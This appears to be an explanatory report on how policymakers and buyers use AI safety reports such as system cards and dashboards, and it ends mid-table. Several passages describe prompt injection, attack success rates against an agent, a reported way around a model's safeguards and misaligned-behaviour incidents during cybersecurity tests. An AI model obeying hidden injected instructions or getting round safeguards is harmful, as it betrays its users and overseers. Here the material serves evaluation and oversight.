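# How policymakers and deployers draw conclusions from AI model safety reports

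## Safety reports and the people who rely on them

AI developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as lying to a user. Many publish some of their findings, and independent testers publish their own. A safety report is any published account of a model's risks based on testing. Legislators, regulators, public-sector buyers and companies use these reports to judge whether a model is safe enough for a given purpose.

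### The kinds of report

The fullest kind of safety report is the system card, a long document that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example. Staff at Anthropic, a US developer, ran most of the tests, and outside groups, including the evaluator METR and the security company Gray Swan, ran others. The card is 212 pages long and opens with a four-page summary, followed by sections on catastrophic risks, hacking ability, harmful requests, the model's safety as an agent (a program that uses tools as well as answering questions), its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intended), its welfare and its general capabilities. It is dated 1 September. Ten weeks later Anthropic released the next version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz reviewed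 the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic will replace the card several times during a purchase that takes a year.

A "system card" does not always describe a whole system. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) distinguishes between describing a model, describing the whole product built around it, and recording a particular test, but developers mix these in practice. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 product combined several models with a router that chose between them, and its system card focused on some of those models.

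An evaluation dashboard is a web page of test results that its owner updates over time. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarizes each recent model in plain language and cites the relevant sections of its system card. Anthropic chooses which tests to include. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the entry for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 covers elections and agents, so a buyer cannot directly compare the two. OpenAI has a similar page, which covered nine models when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared developers' safety documents in 2025.

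Leaderboards rank models by score, and outside organisations often compile them. The research group Epoch AI keeps one for general ability. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* page shows the model with an index score of 130, tied with two others for 164th of 248 models. It ranked first of 60 when it was released in June 2024. Another leaderboard, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on 10 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Both leaderboards measure ability, so a high rank on either is not evidence of safety, and greater ability increases some risks, including hacking.

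### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a score is the resulting number. One benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card has 61 requests for malicious code or similar help, which the model should refuse, and 61 sensitive but legitimate security requests, which it should carry out. Anthropic ran each request ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Neither number means much alone, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the malicious requests.

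Attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed under stated conditions. The card uses it mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page and the agent obeys it. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show how much hangs on "under stated conditions":

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection probes | With injection probes |
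|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks: chance of a success within 1 attempt | 0.1% | not given |
| The same set: chance of a success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | not given |
| Attacker trained on the test scenarios, coding: share of all attempts that succeed | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| The same attacker: scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The probes are a filter that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it. A reader could accurately quote the top row to describe Fable 5.1 as nearly immune, or the bottom row to alarm a committee. Anthropic describes the trained attacker as a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with each new attempt.

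A result's test configuration consists of the model version, prompts, tools, safeguards and number of attempts. The configuration can even determine which model answers. In the coding test with the trained attacker, a safety filter diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the 9.26% figure mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testers also get configurations wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier cards were labelled as having the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off when it was on.

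A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to treating a model as more dangerous, usually by adding safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers a model that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers a model that could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

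No formula turns scores into these verdicts. On a simulated political influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced training against harmful requests had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. Both scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was at or near the test's ceiling and its targets were simulated users, who may be easier to persuade than people. These reasons are sound, but the developer that set the threshold is also deciding whether the evidence is good enough to count.

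A risk threshold does not by itself determine whether a company releases a model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI released it with its more dangerous hacking functions blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company kept that model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, although the company's threshold policy did not require this.

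### How the documents have grown

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, is eight pages long, including two pages of references. In the one-page safety section, Anthropic names the areas it tested (weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy), gives no scores, and concludes that the model stayed below the company's thresholds. The Mythos Preview card, from April 2026, is 245 pages long, and its alignment assessment takes up about 90 of them.

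That comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat, because the 2024 document was a supplement to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). Comparing full cards is fairer. The Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages in the 2025 card for Claude 4, half the length of the Mythos Preview card a year later. The longest so far may be the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

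In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues compiled page counts for OpenAI documents from 2019 onward.

| Developer and model | Year | Pages | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (addendum) | 2024 | 8 | the document |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 2025 | 122 | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 245 | the document |
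| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 212 | the document |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 | Khuu and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2025 | 60 or 64 | Khuu and colleagues, who give both |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27 | Khuu and colleagues |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 2025 | 17 | Future of Life Institute |

The steep rise in page counts comes from Anthropic's reports. OpenAI's cards grew much longer between 2020 and 2023, and their length has since varied with the size of the release. Google's 17 pages understate what it published, because a separate 45-page paper held further results. Google had also promised a fuller technical report later. Page counts are also becoming less meaningful as developers publish on the web. OpenAI put the GPT-6 Astra card on a website, next to a much shorter *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

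A card's length is a poor measure of how much safety evidence it contains. About 40 pages of the Fable 5.1 card report general capabilities, and another 27 concern the model's welfare. But a careful reader now has to choose which tenth of a card to read, whereas the Claude 3.5 addendum in 2024 contained no more than a page of evidence.

### Readers and their decisions

Legislators and the staff who brief them have to decide whether to write a rule and what it should require. The rule would apply to many models over many years, while each system card describes a single release. Comparisons between developers would help most, but they are hard to make from system cards because each company defines its own thresholds.

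To decide whether a developer has met its obligations and whether to step in, a regulator needs a report whose statements are specific enough to check. Khuu and colleagues manually identified 74 claims in the GPT-5 card and traced them to 22 implied requirements. Twenty-nine of the claims supported a single requirement, on biological and chemical capability. Another requirement, on users' emotional dependence, rested on a statement that OpenAI would continue its research, which gives an inspector nothing to test a model against.

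A procurement officer decides whether to sign a contract, what use it will cover, and what conditions to attach. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a review team that receives a thick package from a supplier and still cannot tell which model the supplier tested, which configuration the buyer will get, or whether the results for one apply to the other.

Deployers are organisations, such as companies and public agencies, that use a model in their own products or work. A company choosing a model usually has a particular task in mind, so it needs the result closest to that task, which may appear well below the most prominent one. On Anthropic's dashboard, the chance that a prompt injection succeeds against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts is 7.1% overall, but 0.2% for coding and 24.4% for work in which the model operates a computer through its screen. A firm buying a coding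 assistant should therefore look at the coding figure, and a firm automating its web forms should look at the computer-use figure.

### Duties to report

In 2024 Anthropic cited its own policy and its voluntary commitments to governments as reasons for its testing. By September 2026 it also cited two regulatory regimes it had to comply with, one Californian and one European.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report on their websites when they release a new model. The largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

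The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send a detailed model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The public may get only a summary, so European regulators and buyers may judge the same model from different documents.

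The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too.

### What counts as an accurate judgement

To decide well, these readers need a deployment risk judgement, which is an estimate of how often and how severely a model will fail in a particular use. The judgement is accurate if it is close to the frequency and severity of the failures that would occur in that use, and if the reader is no more certain than the evidence justifies.

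A deployer can check how often common failures happen. For example, a shop that expects its assistant to misstate the refund policy in two out of a hundred conversations can sample conversations and count the errors. Rare and severe failures happen too seldom to count this way, so the best available standard is the estimate of specialists who have seen the full test records and know the planned use. This standard is weaker because specialists also revise their views. In August 2026, Anthropic, which knows its models better than any outsider, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

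Readers can trust a report and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A buyer can trust Anthropic's figures completely, and with good reason, but apply the 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 to an assistant that works through a screen, where the corresponding figure is more than three times as high. A buyer may also find a dashboard much more pleasant to read than a 212-page card without making a better estimate from it. And a reader who remembers "7.1%" a week later may have forgotten that it refers to 15 attempts. A short questionnaire can measure trust, satisfaction and recall, but measuring accuracy requires a correct answer for comparison, which is harder to obtain.

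Two organisations can both judge a model accurately and still make different decisions about it. A hospital and a games studio could agree on exactly how often the model will fail, but the studio might buy it while the hospital does not.

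## What policymakers and buyers do with the reports

Most of what researchers know about the readers of safety reports comes from interviews. In each of six studies, researchers interviewed between eight and nineteen people about how they use test scores, leaderboards or documents describing AI systems. Two of the research teams also watched people read. One team used documents that technology companies had published, and the other used a website it had built. None of the six teams watched a policymaker or deployer read a system card like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

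People's accounts of how they read these reports are not fully reliable. A procurement officer who glanced at a summary table and signed the contract is unlikely to tell an interviewer so, and someone who claims to ignore rankings may still feel reassured by a high one.

### Ruling models out

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, mostly for 45 minutes to an hour. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. The researchers asked about benchmarks in general, so many of the answers are about a model's ability and only some are about its safety.

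Almost everyone used scores to compare models, but they disagreed about what a good score justifies. The academics treated beating the previous best as success in itself. People in product and policy jobs might reject a model over a low score, but a high score only led them to test it further.

Passes and failures should be treated differently because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail in use as well, whereas a model may pass only because the test left out what customers will do. One scientist who builds safety tests for a product company told the interviewers that he gets very nervous when colleagues call a model ready to launch because of a benchmark. He said nobody can know in advance how people will use it.

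The evidence that low scores stop models is weaker than it first looks, because the examples come from people who build models, not from buyers turning down finished products. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project. The safety scientist described working late nights to repair a model whose scores had dropped shortly before release. A software developer in the product group said he had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. Low scores probably do lead companies to delay or cancel their own models, but these interviews provide little evidence about whether a low published score stops a purchase.

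The policy and product interviewees had a more basic complaint, that scores rank models without showing whether any is good enough. An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm cannot tell from these scores whether to rely on the models now or wait until they reach 95% or 99%. If human lawyers score 60% on the same questions, the models are already doing very well. Safety scores have the same problem. A buyer can compare how often Mythos 5.1 and another model refuse malicious requests, but those figures don't show how much harm the requests the models fail to refuse would do in the buyer's own product.

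Several people had therefore stopped using public scores for more than a first look. The safety scientist's company wrote its own tests because no public benchmark follows its policy on what counts as a safe answer. His team also rarely reports a single number, since one measure often improves as another gets worse, and he said this drives the developers "nuts". The chief technology officer's company checked its models' answers by hand. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to clinical work. In-house testing like this takes money and expertise that a small public agency may not have.

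Hardy and colleagues warn that people in interviews like to appear competent, and they call for studies that observe behaviour. The warning applies with some force to their main finding, since "I would never deploy a model because of one score" is the respectable professional answer. Some of the people who gave it may work in places where a good score is enough to get a model deployed. The team also recruited participants partly through professional contacts and referrals, and interviewed only a few people who had deliberately stopped using benchmarks.

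### Asking colleagues

If scores only narrow the field, people must choose among the remaining models on some other basis. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they pick language models for their work. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. The team recruited them through the computer science department at the University of Waterloo in Canada and through participants' own contacts.

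| What the researchers described | How many of the eight |
|---|---|
| Following colleagues' recommendations | 7 |
| Letting cost drive the choice | 5 |
| Knowing little or nothing of leaderboards before the study | 5 |
| Trying models out until one worked | 4 |
| Using leaderboards to narrow the choice | 3 |
| Feeling pressure to compare their work with the best-ranked models | 3 |

Sadeghi and colleagues recorded scepticism about leaderboards in six of the eight people they interviewed, and only three used leaderboards to narrow a choice. Five had barely heard of leaderboards, so they could not have been relying on them. These counts fit poorly with the paradox the paper describes, in which all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them. The team also showed participants a short visual guide to the different types of leaderboard during each interview, so some of the distrust must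 have been a first impression, as must some of the unanimous preference for leaderboards where people vote on models' answers.

The few who did use rankings were somewhat inconsistent, since they only half trusted them. But they treated a high rank as a hint about where to start looking and then tested the model themselves, which is reasonable.

The evidence that people rely on colleagues is stronger. One participant attributed 90% of their model use to recommendations. Another ranked peers first as a source, independent companies second and the developer last. Several waited to see whether other people adopted a new model before trying it. Colleagues' advice may pass safety information to people who will never open a system card, but only if someone in the chain has read one, and that may not have happened if everyone is waiting for a colleague's verdict.

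These were researchers choosing tools for their own experiments, so a bad choice would do little harm, and they had no contract to sign or public to answer to. They were also far more technical than most buyers. Even so, one of them could not say what a score of 68% or 72% meant on MMLU, one of the best-known tests of general knowledge, and a council's purchasing team is unlikely to understand such scores any better.

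Reputation seems to matter among specialists too. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies about reports on AI evaluations. Three of them said that people in the field mostly judge evaluators informally, by their past work and standing. Many reports give few details about who did the testing, so readers who do not already know the evaluators have little basis for judging them.

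### What policy staff say they need

Two of the experts who spoke to Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers are short of time and technical background, and often read evaluation reports only "at a high level". The team concluded that auditors currently make more use of the reports than policymakers do.

This is plausible but second-hand. One of the two researches policy on evaluations, and the other supports the delivery of evaluations or the development of standards for them. People in such jobs probably meet policymakers often. Still, "at a high level" could mean reading a four-page summary carefully, skimming the headings of a long report, or listening to an aide for five minutes, and a legislator would learn very different things from each.

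Between February and April 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed a group that included some policy staff for *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The paper gives the number of interviews as ten in some places and twelve in others. Twelve is the better figure, because the appendix describes twelve participants. Five had policy roles, but three of them also run evaluations or lead evaluation teams at government agencies. The other two, a policy assistant in EU politics and the head of policy at a North American non-profit, work on policy without producing evaluations themselves.

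All five said that policy readers need clear conclusions because they don't have time to piece together the technical details. They also wanted to know who had reported a result, particularly whether it was the model's developer or someone independent. Most cared whether another tester could repeat the test. Some said that results are hard to compare across models when testers have used different settings. Policy staff were also the main group asking for enough background to judge what a score means for a decision.

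These requests conflict. A reader who wants the conclusion in a sentence also wants its source, settings and limits, which take up space. Usually, someone else interprets the results and gives the reader the conclusion. For a system card, that is normally the developer, whose involvement the policy staff wanted to know about. Reuel and colleagues tried to address the conflict by building a website with a plain summary view and a detailed research view.

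The team recruited participants through its own networks, and the participants knew their answers would help shape this website. People in that position tend to ask for a lot. They may sincerely want to know who ran a test and still make the same decision once they know. Interviews can record what information people want, but it takes an experiment to find out whether having it changes their judgement.

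### What suppliers tell public buyers

Public procurement leaves written records, which make it possible to check some of what people say. In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 member organisations. It created the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI products to government. The questions cover the product's purpose, its training data, and how the supplier tested it and manages risks. A supplier has to fill one in before joining the coalition or selling to its members, and the coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a public registry.

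A FactSheet is far shorter than a system card and describes a finished product, such as a chatbot for residents, which often runs on another company's model. With either document, the buyer has to decide from the supplier's own account whether a system is safe enough.

For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each one on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, then settled their disagreements. The scale measures how much relevant information an answer contains, not whether the information is true.

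Suppliers did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. They did worst on training data and testing. On training data, 22 received the lowest score and ten the middle one. A typical weak answer was that the supplier had collected the data with "proprietary methods". On testing, Kuehnert and colleagues say in one passage that 22 suppliers received the lowest score and in another that 21 did. Either way, more than half of the suppliers reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it.

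The numbers suppliers did give were hard to use. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the questions. None of the suppliers who reported results had used a public set of test questions, so an agency could not compare products. Another supplier answered that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. A busy department would want to know that, along with how many of the faster reports contain mistakes.

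The team then interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies about how they used these forms. The agencies ranged from a city of about 20,000 people to a jurisdiction of more than five million. Their staff wanted different things from the same document. A finance specialist in the smallest city did not care how the AI worked, only whether it solved the problem. An AI programme manager in a much larger city said they were always thinking about training data, because of the risks to women and people of colour. A good description of the product's purpose would satisfy the finance specialist but would not help the programme manager assess those risks.

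When agencies could not find what they needed to know about quality in the form, they often relied on certificates. Many suppliers hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, which cover matters such as a company's security and management practices. No equally established certificate covers an AI product's accuracy or bias, so agencies used evidence about the company in place of evidence about the system. A supplier with excellent security can still sell a chatbot that gives residents the wrong deadline for a benefit claim.

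The other response was to talk to the supplier. A privacy specialist recalled one company that had given honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The company and the agency then worked on the problems together. Kuehnert and colleagues draw on accounts like this one for their main recommendation, that agencies treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and get their evidence about quality from audits, trials and tests.

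That advice fits the scores well. The evidence that such conversations usually happen is weaker, consisting of participants' recollections and the researchers' suggestions about what an official could ask next. The researchers attended coalition meetings for months and may well have seen officials and suppliers discuss the forms there, but they did not treat the meetings as data. They also worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders, which may have inclined them to view the form favourably even though it often came back half empty.

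Suppliers gave two main reasons for saying so little. They feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests, and many did not know how the underlying model had been trained, because they had bought access to it from a developer. If anyone has published that training information, it is in the developer's system card. Someone would have to read the card alongside the FactSheet and work out which of its results still hold for the finished product. It is not clear whose job that is, and the supplier and the agency may each assume that the other is responsible for checking the model.

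### Watching people read

The closest study to direct observation is *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, by Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova. Between July and October 2023, they held hour-long sessions with 19 people who had helped inform AI regulation or public policy. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and sixteen were in the United States. Each participant chose one of five kinds of document, opened a completed example in a browser and said aloud what came to mind while inspecting it, and the researchers asked questions along the way.

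The documents came from Google, Microsoft and Meta. One of them, Meta's "System Card", explained how Instagram chooses which posts to show. It had little in common with the long reports on dangerous abilities and safeguards that are now called system cards.

The participants read the documents skeptically, looking for what the companies had left out and asking why. A researcher noticed that Meta's Instagram card gave only some of the rules for selecting posts, and suspected that Meta had picked the harmless ones. The researcher wanted the full list to work out which rules might hurt which groups. An attorney objected that Google's document on a face detection algorithm separated the model from its uses, "which is where the harms happen". Another attorney, reading Microsoft's note on software that judges whether text is positive or negative, thought the limitations were so serious that listing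 them was not enough to justify selling the product.

The session itself may have caused some of this suspicion. Before participants saw any document, they had listed the questions an ideal one would answer, and people who have just made such a list notice the gaps in a real document more readily. On the other hand, the researchers were working for Microsoft, and some of the people they approached refused to join a study funded by a technology company. The researchers suspect that those who did take part were friendlier to the industry than average, which makes their criticism more telling.

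One researcher who took part reported almost the opposite reaction, describing looking at information about possible harms and "not caring about it because it's there". This is a single remark, but it suggests that when a developer describes a danger at length in a safety report, some readers may feel that somebody has dealt with it.

The sessions captured first reactions from people practised in criticising technology companies. Kawakami and colleagues did not ask participants to make a deployment decision or test whether they had understood the material correctly. A buyer with a deadline, a budget and a preferred supplier may be much less inclined to look for faults in the same pages. The sessions also do not show how a reader would cope with 200 pages of test results.

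### The export controls of June 2026

Government decisions about particular models may also show how policymakers use safety reports. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. The law firm called this an unprecedented use of export controls. Anthropic responded by switching off all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

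Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to restrain its hacking ability, to the public that same week. A single long system card covers both models, and officials had a strong reason to consult it. But the warning that may have triggered the order came from Amazon rather than from the card. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a possible way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon told the government. Anthropic said that this warning appeared to have prompted the order, and it disputed how serious the finding was.

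Two days after the order, a senior administration official gave a different emphasis, blaming the way Anthropic had reacted to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). No test of a model could have confirmed or refuted this complaint, because it was about the company's conduct.

Duncan also describes two earlier disputes between the two sides. The first, the previous winter, was over military use of Anthropic's systems. The second, more recent, was over a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. Officials considered export controls then too, but held off when Anthropic withdrew the access. Any of this could have influenced the decision in June, in addition to Amazon's finding or instead of it.

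By 18 June the government had given no official explanation. Its letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published, cited the department's legal authority over technology that a foreign military or spy agency might obtain, but did not describe its evidence. Officials might have studied the system card, repeated Amazon's test, run their own tests or done none of these, and people outside the government could not tell which. The episode is therefore poor evidence that governments act on safety reports or that they ignore them.

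Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that day to ask what risk the department had seen in leaving the models online and what analysis its officials had done before imposing the controls. They also asked whether Anthropic's models could do anything that other companies' models could not. System cards do little to answer that last question, because developers use different tests and thresholds.

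The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days.

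## How readers decide what to read and when to stop

A procurement officer cannot read all of a 212-page system card in an afternoon, let alone the cards for three rival models. Nobody seems to have recorded which pages such a reader chooses. Researchers have studied how people make similar choices when searching websites, archives and computer programs. Many of these researchers use information foraging theory, which two researchers at Xerox developed in the 1990s.

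### Scent, patches and moving on

Information foraging theory comes from biology. A bird eating berries has to choose a bush, and then decide when the bush is bare enough to leave. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applied this reasoning to people searching a collection of more than a million news articles and other documents. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) developed it into a general theory with models of patches, scent and diet.

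An information patch is a cluster of information that a reader can work through in one place, such as a chapter, a table or a web page. Information scent refers to the cues, such as headings, links and bold figures, that a reader uses to guess what information they lead to. A reader's diet is the types of information they bother with.

Finding a patch takes time, and so does reading it. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, sets out the 1999 formula for how fast a reader gains information:

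R = G / (T_B + T_W)

G is the total information gained, T_B is the time spent between patches, and T_W is the time spent within them. R is the average gain per unit of time.

Most patches yield less as the reader goes on. A reader may find the main figures in a results table within a minute, and only a footnote by the fifth. The biologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch like this, and Pirolli and Card adopted his answer, the marginal value theorem. A reader should leave when the gain from one more minute falls to the average rate available elsewhere, counting the time it takes to get there. Readers with good alternatives should therefore leave sooner, so someone with six reports to compare should spend less time on each than someone with a single report.

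The diet model deals with what readers ignore. Bryant repeats Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a business by email. Each order earns her $10, one junk message in a hundred saves her $10, and any message takes a minute to read, so reading junk is worth an average of 10 cents a minute. If she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, orders bring in about 4 cents for each minute of waiting and reading, and she should read the junk as well. If she gets an order every hour, they bring in about 16 cents a minute, and she should ignore all the junk. The amount of junk doesn't change either answer. By the same logic, a developer cannot get busy readers to study detail that is slow to read and yields little by publishing more of it. Adding useful tables that are quick to read makes them less likely to study it.

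### A buyer with an hour

Suppose a buyer has an hour to spend on six safety reports, each on a different model. In every report, the results table takes 5 minutes to find and 5 to read. The methods section, which explains how the testers got the results, takes 20 minutes to find, because parts of it are in an appendix and footnotes, and 30 to read. The gains below are invented.

| Patch | Time to find | Time to read | Gain | Gain per minute |
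|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results table | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 units | 0.5 |
| Methods section | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 units | 0.24 |

The methods section contains more than twice as much information as the table, but the buyer takes it in at less than half the speed. In an hour, the buyer can read all six tables and gain 30 units of information, or read one table and its methods section and gain 17. A buyer who wants the most information per minute will therefore read only the tables.

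Suppose the developer tested the best-scoring model with a safety filter that the buyer's version will not have, and reported this in the methods section. That fact could change the buyer's decision, so a buyer who misses it could choose the wrong model despite having gained the most information from their reading.

The theory can allow for this if gain means an improvement in the outcome. Bryant gives another of Pirolli's examples, in which a shopper sees a product for X dollars, then finds it for Y dollars on a price comparison site. If the shopper values the time and effort of the visit at C dollars, the information is worth X − Y − C. If the site had shown nothing cheaper, the shopper would have learned a lot about prices but been slightly worse off.

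Measured this way, the methods section may be worth far more than 12 units. If there is a 10% chance that it contains a good reason to reject the model, and avoiding a bad purchase is worth 400 units, reading it is worth 40 units on average, or 0.8 units a minute, which is more than the table is worth per minute. If the chance is only 1%, the section is worth 4 units, or 0.08 a minute, and the buyer should skip it, even though one in a hundred buyers who do so will miss a good reason to reject the model.

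Before opening a section, a buyer can only guess from cues such as the heading whether the chance of finding a reason to cancel the contract is 10% or 1%. A heading like "Evaluation methodology" does not suggest that the section contains one. Buyers may also undervalue avoiding a bad model, since they spend their own time reading but much of the harm from a bad model falls on other people.

### How well the theory predicts behaviour

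To test the theory, researchers need to measure scent without asking the reader. *SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) calculates it from how often words occur together in large collections of text. Someone looking for "medical treatments for cancer" should find a link containing "patient" and "dose" promising, because those words often appear near "medical" and "cancer". Each word in the link is paired with each word in the reader's goal, and the strength of their association is multiplied by the attention the reader gives to the link word. The link's scent is the sum of these products.

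They then turned scent into a probability. The chance that a reader picks link n is

e^(scent of n / τ) ÷ the sum of e^(scent / τ) over all the links on offer,

where τ sets how random the choice is. A link's chances therefore depend on its neighbours. A moderately relevant heading may attract most readers on a dull page and hardly any on a page with several better ones.

In a first test, four people each carried out two searches on the web, such as finding where to buy a set of film posters. Of the 91 links they clicked, 19 had the strongest calculated scent on the page and 15 the second strongest, while only two were the first link on the page. The evidence on when people leave a website was weaker. Average scent fell just before they left, as the theory predicts, but there were so few cases that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

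The second, larger test compared the recorded clicks of 74 people looking for answers on Yahoo's help pages or on the staff website of Pirolli's research centre with those of three simulated readers. One examined every link on a page and took the best. Another worked down the page until the best link so far was good enough. The third also worked down the page, but decided when to click only by how many links it had passed. The figures are R², the share of the variation in clicks between links that each simulation accounts for, with 1 as a perfect match.

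| Simulated reader | Yahoo help pages | Staff website |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at a good-enough link | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Examines every link and takes the best | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Clicks according to position on the page | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The good-enough simulation also did well at predicting the pages where people turned back, with an R² of 0.80 for Yahoo and 0.73 for the staff website. It tended to turn back when a page's scent fell below the average for earlier pages, which is close to Charnov's rule.

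These figures are impressive for human behaviour, but the researchers made the task easier in several ways. They left out the 30% of pages with the fewest visits. Whenever the simulation chose a different link from the person, they put it back on the person's path before the next choice. They also discarded sessions in which people had used the site's search engine. The figures therefore show that the simulation can predict single steps between popular pages, but they are weaker evidence that it could follow a reader through a whole search.

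In four of the eight tasks on the staff website, none of the participants found the right page, but the simulation that examined every link often did. Fu and Pirolli suggest that the correct links were near the bottom of pages, and that participants missed them because they had already chosen a link higher up.

Computer programs resemble system cards more than help pages do, because programs are long, technical and rarely read from end to end. In *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013) watched ten professional programmers at IBM work on two problems in an unfamiliar program of about 80,000 lines. The programmers talked about following clues roughly four times as often as about theories of what was wrong. When the problem was a broken feature, a foraging model predicted well where they would go next. Given 1,000 possible places, the place they went next would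 be among the model's top 200 about 90% of the time. When the problem was a missing feature, the model did worse than simply comparing the words of the bug report with the words in each part of the program.

The bug report also predicted the programmers' moves better than their own statements of what they were looking for, partly because a computer cannot interpret remarks like "Where is that?" Even so, the result is another reason to be cautious about interviews in which officials describe how they read safety reports.

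Being able to predict where people go doesn't show that they choose well. In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) found that more than half of professional software developers' moves through program code produced less value than the developers had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort than predicted. A wrong guess in code often becomes obvious within minutes, but a legislator who reads the wrong section of a system card may never find out.

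### What the theory predicts about system cards

Information foraging theory describes readers as choosing between "patches" of information by following "scent", the cues that suggest what each patch contains. In a system card, the patches vary in size and include the summary, the chapters and the individual tables. The scent comes from the contents page, the headings and any text the developer put in bold. The theory leads to several predictions about how people read system cards, but none have been tested, because tests of the theory used other material.

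| Prediction about readers of system cards (all untested) | Evidence from other material |
|---|---|
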